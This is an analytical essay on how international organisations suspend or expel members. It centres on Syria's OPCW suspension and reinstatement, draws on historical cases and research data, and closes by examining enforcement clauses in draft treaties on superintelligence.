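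There is a reasonable case for the Conference's rule. The Trench counts 43 members that had not registered for the session and another 14 that had registered but did not vote, some of them because they had lost their votes over unpaid dues. Not every member has a permanent mission in The Hague, where the organisation is based. If the Conference needed two-thirds of the whole membership, absent members could block a decision even if they had no view on it. But the rule also lets a minority of members impose the organisation's harshest penalty on another member.

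The Trench responds to Syrian and Russian claims of a Western plot by noting that yes votes outnumbered no votes in every region. That is correct, but many African and Asian members abstained, so support was weaker than this comparison suggests. African members cast 11 votes in favour and one against, with 16 abstentions. Asian members cast 16 in favour and nine against, also with 16 abstentions. Support was nearly unanimous only in the group of Western European and other states, where 28 of the 29 members voted yes.

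Syria's defenders lost votes, mostly to abstention, between the 2018 vote that created the investigation team and the 2021 vote on suspension. The yes votes rose from 82 to 87 and the no votes fell from 24 to 15. Only Botswana and the Philippines moved from no to yes. Eight others that had opposed the team, including India, South Africa and Viet Nam, abstained on the suspension. No government moved from yes to no, though six, including Mexico and Nigeria, moved from yes to abstention.

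According to the OPCW report, Syria spoke in the debate on its own case, used its right of reply, voted against the proposal and explained its vote afterwards. The South African delegation, by contrast, did not speak at the IAEA's 1988 meeting on South Africa's suspension.

### The dispute over the investigators and the vote

Russia complained that the OPCW and its investigators had exceeded their mandate. The Convention's text gives this argument some support. Article VIII lists the secretariat's tasks, which include verification, technical assistance and telling the Council about unresolved doubts over compliance, but not naming the perpetrator of an attack.

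However, the same article makes the Conference responsible for reviewing compliance and requires the secretariat to carry out any functions the Conference delegates to it. Members could hardly enforce a ban on using chemical weapons if their inspectors could confirm an attack but not identify who was responsible. On balance, the article supports the Conference's decision to create the team. A government that joined in the 1990s could still fairly say that it had not expected a majority vote to create such a power.

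The suspension also had grounds apart from the team's conclusions about Ltamenah. A separate group of OPCW staff had been examining Syria's declaration, and the secretariat still could not confirm that it was accurate and complete. That alone meant Syria had missed the Council's deadline.

Syria's delegate, Rania Alrifaiy, disputed the evidence, asking members to reject "fabricated allegations" and to keep the OPCW from becoming a political tool. According to TASS, she also argued that the decision would encourage terrorists to carry out more chemical attacks. Nine days before the vote, the investigation team had published a second report, on a chlorine attack on the town of Saraqib in February 2018. Syria claimed that terrorist groups had staged the incident. The team examined this claim and found no concrete evidence for it. Quinn and Masterson add that the claim appeared to rest on material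 that Syria had refused to share with the investigators.

Since Assad's fall, inspectors have found munitions, equipment and facilities that his government never declared, so the secretariat was right to doubt the declaration. These finds do not directly prove who attacked Ltamenah. But Meijer reported that a Syrian official told Reuters in May 2026 that the new leadership had located munitions similar to those used in the gas attacks. This makes the old government's denials much harder to believe.

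Other objections concerned motive. Vassily Nebenzia, Russia's representative at the UN, said that the Western campaign against Syria was "all about regime change". Britain's ambassador to the OPCW, Joanna Roper, called the suspension a measured response that upheld the Convention. Several Western governments probably did want Assad gone. That doesn't change whether his air force dropped the bombs, though it may affect whether they would pursue a friendly state as hard.

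China objected both to the content of the decision and to forcing it through by a vote, according to CCTV+'s *Netherlands-Syria/Chemical Weapons* (2021). Under the Convention, members should preferably decide by consensus, but they can vote when consensus proves impossible. Delegations had tried to negotiate a text that everyone could accept. If members could suspend a state only by consensus, the accused state could block its own suspension.

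The Trench warns that, in the longer term, governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America may stop taking sides if they come to see these votes as a contest between West and East. Suspensions would then pass with fewer and fewer yes votes, and would lose legitimacy even when the evidence was good.

### The 2023 decision on transfers to Syria

By November 2023, Syria had been without its vote for two and a half years and had still not submitted a complete declaration. The Conference then used the third paragraph of Article XII for the first time (OPCW, 2023). It decided that Syria had seriously damaged the Convention's object and purpose by continuing to possess and use chemical weapons and by failing to declare and destroy them.

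The Conference recommended that members prevent the transfer to Syria of certain chemical ingredients, manufacturing equipment and related technology. It also asked them to support criminal investigations into the attacks, and urged the General Assembly and the Security Council to act. Forty-eight countries proposed the decision, which passed by 69 votes to 10 (Newsday, 2023). It received 18 fewer votes in favour than the suspension had.

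Trade restrictions, unlike the loss of a vote, can hinder a weapons programme. But Article XII allows the Conference only to recommend them, and each government applies them under its own laws, so a supplier country that opposed the decision could ignore it.

### How Syria got its rights back

A new government took power in Damascus on 8 December 2024. International law treats Syria as the same state whoever governs it, so the new authorities inherited both its obligations and its suspension. In February 2025 Director-General Arias visited Damascus, where the new authorities accepted all of the OPCW's mandates, including that of the investigation team. From March inspectors visited declared and suspected sites, took samples, interviewed former weapons experts and obtained documents that Assad's government had withheld. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General Under Agenda Item 6(C)*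 (2025), Arias credited Qatar's ambassador with mediating.

The terms of the suspension now became a problem for the members. Under C-25/DEC.9, the Conference would reinstate Syria's rights once the Director-General reported that Syria had completed all three measures. A cooperative government could not complete them quickly, because it first had to find out what its predecessor had hidden. In October 2025 the Council adopted a plan for destroying any remaining weapons on site and encouraged the Conference to reconsider the suspension if progress continued.

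On 28 November 2025, the Conference gave the Council the decision on whether to restore Syria's rights and relaxed the test for restoring them. It did this in decision C-30/DEC.8, published as the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025).

| | Terms of April 2021 | Terms of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on restoration | The Conference | The Executive Council |
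| What Syria must have done | Completed all three measures | Made progress, which the Council weighs |
| What the Director-General must report | That Syria has completed the measures | Nothing specified |
| Majority needed without consensus | Two-thirds of members present and voting | Two-thirds of all 41 Council members |

The transfer had a sound legal basis because Article VIII allows the Council to carry out functions that the Conference delegates to it. It was also practical, because the Conference normally meets once a year, while the Council meets as often as it needs to and could act as soon as enough members were satisfied.

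The easier test may fit the Convention better than the original one. Article XII permits suspension until the state "undertakes the necessary action" to conform with its obligations. That could mean until the state has finished, as the 2021 decision required of Syria, or until it has seriously begun.

The 2021 terms were strict, but they appeared to require the Conference to restore Syria's rights once the Director-General had reported success. Syria gave up that assurance in exchange for more flexible terms in 2025. Under the new terms, the Council could take any progress into account and still refuse, and 14 of its 41 members could block restoration by abstaining. A state with less diplomatic support than the new Syrian government might have preferred the old terms. The Conference said its decision set no precedent, but the next suspended state with a new government will surely cite it.

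Evidence of cooperation grew over the following months. In May 2026, Newsday reported, the OPCW announced that inspectors had found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets at previously undeclared sites. On 15 June Syria amended its declaration to add facilities, materials and munitions that Assad's government had left out. But according to Abdulghany, 19 of the 26 issues the secretariat had raised were still unresolved on 29 June. Quinn and Masterson gave the same number for 2020, although the issues may not be the same.

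The Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026 by decision EC-112/DEC.7, six years to the day after it issued its original demands. Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs credits the outcome to consultations that Qatar led (*OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights*, 2026). Sixty-six other states co-sponsored the proposal, and the Council adopted it by consensus, with no member insisting on a vote. The organisation cited "a significant change in circumstances" since Assad's fall as its reason (Taha, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*, 2026).

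On the same day, the Council approved a plan for verifying the destruction of weapons at Al-Qutayfah, north of Damascus, and agreements for inspecting storage sites there and in Homs. Restoring Syria's rights did not certify that its declaration was complete or affect the criminal responsibility of the people who had ordered the attacks. Syria must still resolve the outstanding issues, but the OPCW can no longer offer to restore its vote in return.

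### Did the suspension or the fall of Assad change Syria's conduct?

The timing strongly suggests that Syria began cooperating because Assad fell rather than because it was suspended. His government spent more than three and a half years under suspension without meeting the Council's demands. The Director-General described its record as 11 years of obstruction, a period that began well before the suspension and continued through it. The Director-General visited Damascus about two months after the change of government, and inspectors were at work within four months of it.

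The suspension cannot have ended the main wave of attacks either, because The Trench dates the campaign from 2014 to 2018, before the Conference voted.

The penalty failed to move Assad, who was unlikely to give up his weapons to regain one vote in The Hague. Full compliance would have meant admitting to repeated war crimes and naming the places where his forces had prepared them. He was also fighting a civil war with Russia as his ally.

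The suspension may have had more effect under Assad's successors. It gave the new government a written list of what the OPCW wanted and a visible reward for cooperating. But that government had other reasons to cooperate. Taha notes that it was trying to rebuild relations with Western countries, and it had no interest in protecting Assad's secrets. It might well have opened the sites even if Syria had not been suspended. Meijer describes the suspension as a political signal to Syria that breaches of the Convention were unacceptable. Assad's government ignored that signal, and nobody can tell from this one case whether the penalty deterred any other government.

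Syria stayed in the Convention after its suspension, although opponents of suspension often fear that it will drive a state out, as when North Korea left the IAEA after losing the agency's assistance. Leaving the Convention would have looked like an admission of guilt, and Syria would still have had to cooperate with inspectors under a separate 2013 Security Council resolution.

Because members could not expel Syria and it did not leave, the Convention still bound it when Assad fell. The new government did not have to rejoin the treaty or apply for membership, and inspectors could return under the obligations Syria had accepted in 2013.

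## Which states do organisations suspend, and does it change their conduct?

Assad's government did not change its conduct after losing its vote in The Hague, but one case cannot show whether that is the usual result. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 488 occasions since 1914 on which a state left an international organisation or was suspended by the other members. Their Good Authority article, *Exiting an international organization*, divides these into 387 withdrawals and 101 suspensions. The suspensions took place between 1939 and 2022, at a rate of little more than one a year across 534 organisations.

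The dataset comes mainly from news reports, with gaps filled from archives and by writing to the organisations' staff. It covers organisations with a founding treaty, at least three members and an independent secretariat, which excludes the UN Human Rights Council. It groups the few permanent expulsions with suspensions.

Almost 70% of the suspensions followed political backsliding, such as a coup, a rigged election or a sharp decline in human rights. The rest followed other breaches, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine. These figures exclude suspensions for unpaid dues. *The Punishment Phase* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2014), an early version of the research, suggests why most suspensions follow backsliding. A coup happens on a known date, and the government responsible can reverse it at home. A security dispute usually involves several states, which tend to negotiate or go to arbitration.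 A breach of inspection duties looks more like a security dispute than a coup, so these statistics are only indirect evidence about an inspection agency.

A treaty without a suspension clause gives a member little protection from suspension. The 2014 paper examined the charters of 229 organisations and found a suspension clause in 77 of them, about a third. Only 18 charters combined such a clause with a commitment to democracy, human rights or the rule of law, and only five of those 18 organisations had ever suspended a member for backsliding. Other organisations suspended members for backsliding without having a suspension clause.

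### Which offenders do organisations spare?

The researchers compared backsliding states that lost their rights with those that kept them. The table combines results from their 2014 paper, their 2019 article *Credible Commitments?* and their 2026 summary for Good Authority.

| Characteristic | Chance of suspension | Where reported |
|---|---|---|
| Grave rather than slight backsliding | Higher | 2014 paper (data for 1980–2007) |
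| An earlier suspension | Higher | 2014 paper |
| Alliance with the United States | No statistically significant difference | 2014 paper |
| Large oil resources | Lower | 2019 article (data for 1980–2010) |
| An organisation with many members or demanding voting rules | Lower | 2019 article |
| Greater economic power | Lower | 2026 summary |
| Alliance with a regional power | Lower | 2026 summary |
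| An organisation whose members are mostly democracies | Higher | 2026 summary |

Whether a state is suspended therefore depends on its power as well as its conduct. An organisation that suspends a rich member risks losing that member's money, and a powerful state can often get what it wants alone or through another body. The paper also argues that weaker states have more to lose from damage to their reputation, which gives other members more reason to think suspension will work.

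Regional organisations' rules also affect which states they suspend. The African Union suspended Egypt days after the coup of July 2013, while many Arab leaders were congratulating the country's new president. One of the union's officials said its rules required the suspension until constitutional order returned. The union suspended ten countries between 2008 and 2013, compared with four between 2000 and 2007. Even so, it suspended Guinea-Bissau after a coup in 2012, though not after earlier ones. In 2004 the Caribbean Community suspended Haiti after its elected president lost power, but the Organization of American States, to which Haiti also belonged, did not.

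Statistics of this kind cannot show whether members applied their own rules honestly. Duxbury's *The Participation of States in International Organisations* offers three tests for exclusions based on human rights or democracy: the practice should be compatible with the organisation's founding treaty, fit the organisation's functions, and use clear and coherent criteria. She concludes that most of the practice she studied was legitimate, despite its tensions. The four best-known exclusions from political bodies give rather different results on these tests.

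### The Soviet Union and the League of Nations, 1939

Soviet forces invaded Finland on 30 November 1939, and Finland appealed to the League of Nations. The Soviet Union refused to take part in the proceedings, saying it had friendly relations with the government of Finland. It was referring to a government it had just set up itself. According to a telegram from the American diplomat Tittmann, the League's Assembly answered that the Finnish people did not recognise that government.

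On 14 December the Assembly condemned the invasion and asked the Council, the League's smaller organ, to rule on Soviet membership. Time's *THE LEAGUE* reported that the Assembly's president, Carl Hambro of Norway, obtained unanimity by asking everyone in favour to remain seated. But Ireland's delegate noted in *Extracts from a report from Francis T. Cremins to Joseph P. Walshe* (Cremins, 1939) that Switzerland, China, Bulgaria and the three Baltic states had abstained.

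The same evening the Council resolved that the Soviet Union had "placed itself outside the League of Nations" and was therefore no longer a member (League of Nations, 1939). Article 16(4) of the League's Covenant allowed the Council to expel a member that had violated any of its covenants if every other state represented on the Council agreed. Seven of the 15 Council members voted for the resolution. Finland abstained because it had made the appeal, China, Greece and Yugoslavia also abstained, and the other four members, including the Soviet Union, were absent.

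On a strict reading, the rule was not satisfied, because a state that abstains has not concurred. The lawyer Leo Gross later thought the legal question open enough to write an article called *Was the Soviet Union Expelled From the League of Nations?* The Council's membership also left the expulsion open to question. Egypt, one of the seven states that voted yes, had only just won its seat, according to Papers Past's *Soviet No Longer Member*.

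The charge against the Soviet Union was sound, since the Covenant prohibited invading a neighbour. But the League had treated earlier aggressors more leniently. It did not expel Japan for seizing Manchuria from China in 1931, or Italy for invading Ethiopia in 1935. Both withdrew voluntarily, as did Germany. By the end of 1939 the Soviet Union had signed a pact with Germany and had few supporters in the League, which by then had little influence to lose by expelling it.

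Expelling the Soviet Union from the League of Nations did not help Finland, which gave up territory to end the war in March 1940. Moscow responded that the Covenant no longer bound it. The Soviet Union never rejoined, and by the time the League dissolved itself in 1946, it had a permanent seat and a veto on the UN Security Council.

### South Africa and the General Assembly, 1974

Three vetoes in the Security Council blocked South Africa's expulsion from the United Nations in October 1974. On 12 November the General Assembly's president, Abdelaziz Bouteflika of Algeria, ruled that by rejecting the South African delegation's credentials year after year, the Assembly was refusing to let it take part. Earlier presidents had treated such rejections as a severe condemnation but let the delegation keep its seat. Members upheld Bouteflika's ruling by 91 votes to 22, with 19 abstentions.

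The decision lacked a recommendation from the Security Council, although the vote of 91 to 22 comfortably exceeded two-thirds. The UN's Legal Counsel had advised in 1970 that barring a delegation whose papers were in order would suspend a member's rights in a way the Charter did not provide for. The exclusion therefore does badly on Duxbury's first test. It does better on the second, since the Charter commits the UN to promoting human rights without distinction of race.

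The stated reason was that the delegation represented only a white minority. South Africa's defenders could point out that many governments in the Assembly, including Idi Amin's in Uganda, had never won a free election either, yet kept their seats. Its critics could answer that no other member denied most of its people the vote by law because of their race. The method could still be used against other states. Iran tried it against Israel in 1982, but the Assembly voted not to take the matter up. Steininger (2021), writing about regional human rights bodies, describes credentials procedures as an instrument of "irregular suspension".

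South Africa stayed in the UN but did not change its policies for well over a decade. Its delegation returned in June 1994, two months after the first election in which all adults could vote. By then the country had also faced an arms embargo, trade and financial sanctions, sporting boycotts and a long revolt at home, so nobody can isolate the effect of its exclusion from the General Assembly.

### Russia and the Human Rights Council, April 2022

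The UN General Assembly elects the 47 states on the Human Rights Council. Under the 2006 resolution that created the Council, the Assembly can also suspend a member that commits "gross and systematic violations of human rights". This requires two-thirds of the states present and voting, and no state has a veto. Before 2022 the Assembly had used this power once, against Libya in March 2011, when Muammar Gaddafi's forces were firing on protesters. It suspended Libya without a vote and restored its membership rights that November, after rebels had overthrown Gaddafi.

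The motion against Russia followed the discovery of murdered civilians in Bucha, a town near Kyiv that Russian troops had just left. On 7 April 2022 the Assembly adopted it by 93 votes to 24, with 58 abstentions. That was 79% of the yes and no votes but fewer than half of all UN members. Russia could speak and vote on its own case. The Human Rights Council had set up a commission of inquiry in March, and several states that abstained said the Assembly should wait for its report.

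Their procedural objection was fair, but waiting for the commission would probably not have changed the result. In March 2023 it concluded that Russian forces had committed war crimes, including wilful killings. Russia's conduct met the Assembly's own rule for suspension.

Other states kept their seats even though their conduct might also have met the threshold for suspension. Eritrea sat on the UN Human Rights Council throughout 2022, although UN and Ethiopian investigators had reported grave abuses by its troops in Ethiopia's Tigray region. Eritrea is poor and has few allies, so its own influence is unlikely to have protected it. More likely, far fewer governments cared about Tigray than about the abuses that did lead to suspension.

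Russia announced straight after the vote that it was giving up its seat altogether. In October 2023 it stood for election to the Council again and received 83 votes, losing to Bulgaria and Albania.

### Russia and the Council of Europe, February and March 2022

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union, promotes human rights and the rule of law in nearly every European country. Its Committee of Ministers, where each government has a seat, can suspend the representation of a member that has "seriously violated" its duties under Article 3 of the Statute. Those duties are to uphold the rule of law and human rights and to collaborate sincerely in the organisation's work. Under Article 8, the Committee may also ask the member to withdraw and, if it refuses, end its membership.

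*The Question of Expelling Recalcitrant Member States* (Konstantinos Magliveras, Völkerrechtsblog, 2022) describes how Russia's membership of the Council of Europe ended. The Committee of Ministers suspended Russia on 25 February 2022, the day after it invaded Ukraine. On 15 March Russia gave notice of withdrawal, which would have taken effect at the end of the year under the Council's Statute. The same day, the Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, called for Russia's removal in an advisory opinion, by 216 votes to none with three abstentions. On 16 March the Committee, which decides such matters by a two-thirds majority, declared that Russia had ceased to be a member that day.

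Magliveras criticises Russia's removal on two grounds. The Committee never asked Russia to withdraw, although Article 8 seems to require that request before removal. It also gave Russia no chance to answer the charges, and the Statute provides no appeal. Magliveras considers it legalistic to argue that Russia had no right to attend the meeting because it was suspended. He is right that a state that has lost its seat through suspension needs some other way to be heard before it is expelled.

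There was little to dispute on the merits, because Russia had launched a full-scale invasion of another member, which is hard to reconcile with either part of Article 3. Russia's foreign ministry blamed the NATO and EU countries for turning the organisation into an anti-Russian tool. Those countries did hold a majority and were hostile to Russia by then, but Russia's own conduct was the ground for acting against it.

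The Council of Europe had left comparable conduct unpunished for decades. Before 2022, its Committee of Ministers had never used Article 8 to suspend or expel a member, even when the Parliamentary Assembly urged it to. Turkey has kept troops in northern Cyprus since 1974 and has remained a member. Greece, under a military junta, left in 1969 just before a vote on its suspension. When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the Assembly only suspended its delegation's voting rights. Russia responded by boycotting the sessions and later withholding its dues, and in 2019 the Assembly restored the delegation's full rights, although Russia still held Crimea.

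Expelling Russia from the Council of Europe was the strongest condemnation its Statute allowed, but it did not end the war in Ukraine. It also meant that the European Court of Human Rights has no jurisdiction over anything Russia did after 16 September 2022. Much of the harm fell on Russian citizens, who had been the court's most frequent applicants.

### Acting without a rule

*Outcasting the Aggressor* (Buscemi, 2022) records the measures that many other organisations took against Russia between 24 February and 20 June 2022. The World Bank halted new projects, the World Tourism Organization moved to suspend Russia, and even a scientific body, the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, suspended Russia's participation. *Explaining Variation in the Exclusion of Russia from International Organizations* (Burmester and von Borzyskowski) describes responses to the same offence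 that ranged from expulsion to inaction.

Several of these organisations had no rule to rely on. The scientific council's treaty let it take away rights only for unpaid dues, and the Danube Commission's treaty did not mention suspension at all. Buscemi considers two legal arguments that might fill the gap:

- Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets the other parties to a treaty suspend it, wholly or partly, in response to a material breach. This fits badly, because the organisations wanted to put pressure on Russia rather than to rebalance a broken bargain.
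- General international law allows countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a victim may take to make a wrongdoer stop. But under draft articles by the UN's International Law Commission, an organisation cannot use them against a member for breaking its rules unless those rules provide for it.

Buscemi thinks the second argument might work for old technical bodies with rudimentary rules. Governments dispute the draft articles. The question will probably stay open because a suspended member usually has no court where it can raise it.

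### What happens after a suspension?

Almost 80% of suspended states eventually return to the same organisation, compared with about half of those that withdraw. But organisations sometimes readmit a state that has not fully made the changes they demanded, according to Good Authority. The Arab League readmitted Syria in 2023 with Assad still in power. The Organization of American States excluded Cuba in 1962 for its Marxist-Leninist government and lifted the exclusion in 2009, although the same party still ruled. Cuba said it had no interest in returning.

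*The Reputational Consequences of IO Membership Suspension for Democratic Backsliding* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) is the most detailed test of the consequences of suspension. It is a working draft, so its figures may have changed since. The effect of a suspension is hard to separate from the effect of the coup or crackdown that provoked it, which would frighten investors anyway. The paper therefore controls for the violation itself. It also uses a two-stage model, which first estimates which states break the rules and then what suspension adds.

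Between 1984 and 2017, suspension was associated with a fall of 2.7 points on a commercial index that rates countries' political risk from 0 to 100. The drop was modest, about a fifth of the index's standard deviation, and occurred in poorer states but not in richer ones. A separate score for the investment climate also fell, but in the two-stage model that effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. Suspended states were also more likely to face later sanctions from the Security Council or other bodies. It is less certain that suspension contributed to these sanctions, because the gravest crises tend to produce both.

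Suspension does not seem to have changed how governments ruled. It brought no measurable improvement in democracy, no earlier elections and no reduction in civil war. Human rights were worse in suspended states, probably because their situation was already deteriorating. The study lacked comprehensive data on smaller concessions, such as lifting a curfew or appointing a transitional government, so suspension may achieve more than these findings show.

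The individual cases are consistent with the statistics on the main point. In Greece, Libya, South Africa and Syria, the government that other members had punished did not reform itself to get back in. Greece rejoined the Council of Europe in November 1974, months after the junta collapsed. Libya, South Africa and, at the OPCW, Syria also recovered their rights only after a different government had taken over. Exclusion may have helped to weaken the old rulers.

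Some states respond by leaving. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger quit the West African bloc ECOWAS after it suspended them over coups, and formed their own alliance. The Maldives left the Commonwealth in 2016 when it faced suspension. Russia gave up three memberships in 2022, and North Korea left the IAEA in 1994. Buscemi explains that resigning is attractive because a government can tell its own people that it chose to leave. Yet states rarely give up a membership they value. In May 2022 Russian politicians also talked of leaving the World Trade Organization and the World Health Organization, but then dropped the subject. Across all organisations, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas estimate that governments do not carry out about 90% of their threats to withdraw.

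### Do organisations pick on the weak, or fail to act?

The statistics support much of the sceptical view that strong states use suspension against weak states that lack allies. Among states that have backslid, those with oil, a large economy or a powerful regional ally are less likely to lose their rights. Cuba's exclusion from the Organization of American States in 1962 also fits this view. Nicaragua, Paraguay and Haiti were all dictatorships at the time, but they remained members because they were on Washington's side in the Cold War.

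Russia is an exception. It is one of the world's largest oil producers and a permanent member of the Security Council, and Buscemi points out that its treatment contradicts the finding about oil. One case does not overturn a pattern drawn from decades of data, but it does suggest that isolation matters separately from weakness. The Soviet Union in 1939 and Russia in 2022 were both great powers that had lost the support of most of the governments voting. Isolation is not enough where a strong state has a veto, as at the Security Council.

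The other reading is that organisations are too timid. The 2014 paper starts by asking why suspensions are rare when backsliding is common. *Who Is Punished?* (Donno, 2010) likewise found that regional organisations vary greatly in whether they respond to violations of democratic norms, even in democratic regions. In 2018 the European Parliament triggered the EU's suspension clause against Hungary, where Viktor Orbán's party had been dismantling democratic checks since 2010. Other governments then held hearings for years without voting to suspend Hungary's rights. Before they could take away its vote, every other member would have had to agree that the breach was serious and persistent, so one ally could protect Hungary.

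Suspensions can be rare because the threat of suspension deters most members from breaking the rules, as the 2014 paper acknowledges. Deterrence could explain why some governments never stage a coup, but it cannot explain why others break the rules openly and keep all their rights.

Among states that have broken the rules, the evidence for inaction is stronger than the evidence for favouritism, because most of them never face suspension. Favouritism then helps to decide which few do. Large memberships and demanding voting rules contribute to both inaction and favouritism, because they reduce suspensions and give a violator's friends more chances to block one.

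The studies provide much less evidence about states that have done nothing wrong. They compare governments that had already staged a coup, rigged an election or abused their citizens, to see which ones other states punished. A suspension on a false or trivial charge would hardly show up in these comparisons. A low rate of suspension therefore does not show that a government is safe from a hostile majority, though the rules that let guilty states escape suspension may also protect an innocent one.

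## What do AI agency blueprints say about suspension and expulsion?

Three published draft treaties on advanced AI have no clause on suspending or expelling a member in their articles on governance, disputes and withdrawal, where one would expect it. Two of them would instead let an executive organ take away a state's AI chips, a far heavier penalty than the loss of voting rights that Syria endured for five years at the OPCW.

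All three drafts aim to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until developers know how to do it safely. The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the most detailed one, the MIRI agreement, in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the text of its articles with a commentary and historical precedents. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA). This ISIA draft shares most of its wording with the MIRI agreement but has quite different institutions. *An international treaty to implement a global compute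 cap* (Miotti, 2023) is much shorter and leaves the agency to later negotiation.

| | MIRI agreement, by Scher and colleagues | ISIA draft, from If Anyone Builds It | Miotti's treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause on suspension or expulsion | None in the articles on governance, disputes and withdrawal | None | None |
| Loss of vote for unpaid dues | None (only Executive Council members pay) | None | None |
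| Plenary | None | Conference of the Parties, one vote each | Yearly conference with no voting rule |
| Who decides that a state has broken the treaty | Executive Council, at first the United States and China | Executive Council of 15 | Not specified |
| Majority needed | Consensus | Simple majority | Not specified |
| Grounds for a penalty | Any violation | Any violation | Not specified |
| Penalties | More monitoring, surrender of AI hardware, a call for sanctions, a recommendation of protective action | The same four | None |
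| Sale of AI chips to non-parties | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial | No rule |
| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice, with surrender of chip clusters | 12 months' notice, with surrender of chip clusters | 6 months' notice |

Other blueprints exist, including the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, a 2023 proposal from which Miotti took some principles. A suspension clause for an AI agency may therefore exist outside these three drafts.

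A government that signed a draft with no suspension clause would not know whether the other members could legally suspend it. The same uncertainty arose in 2022, when several organisations suspended Russia without a rule that allowed it.

### Why would most parties have no vote to lose?

The parties to the MIRI agreement form a coalition with an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body, but no plenary. The Council begins with the United States and China as its only members and can expand. It sets policy, adopts the budget, approves inspections of suspected sites and appoints the Director-General, who runs the technical body.

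Parties outside the Council have no vote on any of this, and they can join it only if the existing members agree. The Council may invite some of them to join its debates, and it must hold a review conference every three years to which all are invited. A party can also complain about another party, ask for an inspection and suggest amendments, which the Council is free to ignore. Syria lost its vote at the OPCW, but an ordinary party to the MIRI agreement would not have one to begin with.

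The usual penalty for unpaid dues would have no purpose either, because only Council members contribute to the regular budget.

Scher and colleagues defend the small Council because it reflects who leads in AI and because an agreement that only a few states control is easier to adapt as the technology changes. They add that the Council emulates the board of governors in the nuclear system. The resemblance is slight, since the IAEA's Board has 35 members and answers to a plenary that elects most of them.

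Under Article III.3, "all proactive Executive Council decisions require consensus among members". A decision that a state has violated the agreement would presumably count as proactive, and the article makes no exception for a Council member accused of the violation. The United States or China could therefore block any finding against itself, much as a permanent member of the Security Council can veto its own expulsion from the UN. Both would have to agree to penalise any other party. A close ally of either would be fairly safe, but no other Council member could block a penalty against a state that both distrusted.

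The consensus rule has the opposite effect wherever a party needs permission. The MIRI agreement bans training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations that chips perform. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side may withhold it. Sales of chip-making equipment between parties need a consensus of the Council. Transfers of AI chips need approval from the technical body, whose decisions any Council member can veto.

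The United States and China would therefore have to act together to punish a party, but either could refuse it new chips or permission to train without having to show that the party had done anything wrong. Of the powers in the draft, this is the closest to the loss of benefits that suspension from the IAEA would bring, but suspension requires a two-thirds vote of the IAEA's plenary.

### What can the Council do about a violation?

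A dispute under Article XI starts when one party notifies another of a concern and informs the Director-General and the Council. The accused party must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If that does not resolve the matter, the complaining party can ask the Council to help adjudicate, and it can request an inspection. If the Council determines that there was a violation, Article XI.3 lets it act to prevent dangerous AI activities or to reprimand the state. It may:

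- require additional monitoring or restrictions on the state's AI activities;
- require the state to relinquish AI hardware;
- call for sanctions;
- recommend that parties take Protective Actions, which can include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

Under Article XI.3 of the agreement, the Council could take a state's chips after one breach, however minor, even if the state had already corrected it. By contrast, the IAEA can suspend only persistent violators, and the OPCW only states that have missed a deadline. The two founding members might well be more patient in practice, but the text leaves that to them.

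In their commentary, Scher and colleagues name Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for these four responses. They cite the article's collective measures but not its suspension of rights. They also describe the measures as a power of the Convention's Executive Council, but the Conference recommends them. The error matters because both penalties need the approval of the Conference, a plenary in which every member can vote, and the MIRI agreement has no such body.

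Scher and colleagues do not explain why they left suspension out. One likely reason is that their agreement gives most parties few rights that could be suspended. Another is that they want to stop dangerous training, and taking away a party's vote would not stop it. Assad's response to Syria's suspension supports the view that suspension would not be enough.

The article introduces the four responses with "may include", so they are examples. The Council could argue that a reprimand might also include suspending a party's remaining rights, such as its right to lodge complaints or attend the review conference. That reading is possible, though every example concerns either the state's AI activities or outside pressure on it. Expulsion would be much harder to read into the text, because a party that lost its membership would also lose its permission to own AI chips, and such a large consequence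 would probably be stated explicitly.

The Council may not need to interpret the existing text broadly, however, because it can amend it. Under Article XIV, an amendment takes effect as soon as the Council reaches consensus. The Council must send its proposal to all parties with an explanation, but it does not need their consent. The United States and China could therefore add a suspension or expulsion clause at any time. A government that joined because the original draft had no such clause could only protest or withdraw.

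The draft also has no rule on restoration. Article XI.3 does not specify how much hardware a state must give up, who receives it, or whether the state gets it back. By contrast, in 2021 the OPCW gave Syria a list of measures that would end its suspension.

### Chips as the benefit of membership

Article I allows only parties to own or operate AI chips and factories that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. It excludes non-parties "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth".

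Several later articles put this into practice. Under Article V, each party has 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find any chip cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 processors and move it into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Article VII subjects these facilities to continuous on-site verification. Under Article VI, sales of AI chips between parties have a presumption of approval, while sales to non-parties have a presumption of denial.

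The restrictions on non-parties would extend well beyond AI. Article VI also bars selling them other advanced chips unless the technical body authorises it. The definition covers every chip made with a 28-nanometre or more advanced process, which would include the processors in modern smartphones. However, the draft does not stop a non-party from renting chips over the internet from a data centre inside a party, which inspectors would monitor. Scher and colleagues note that the coalition could ban this too, along with remote access to AI models.

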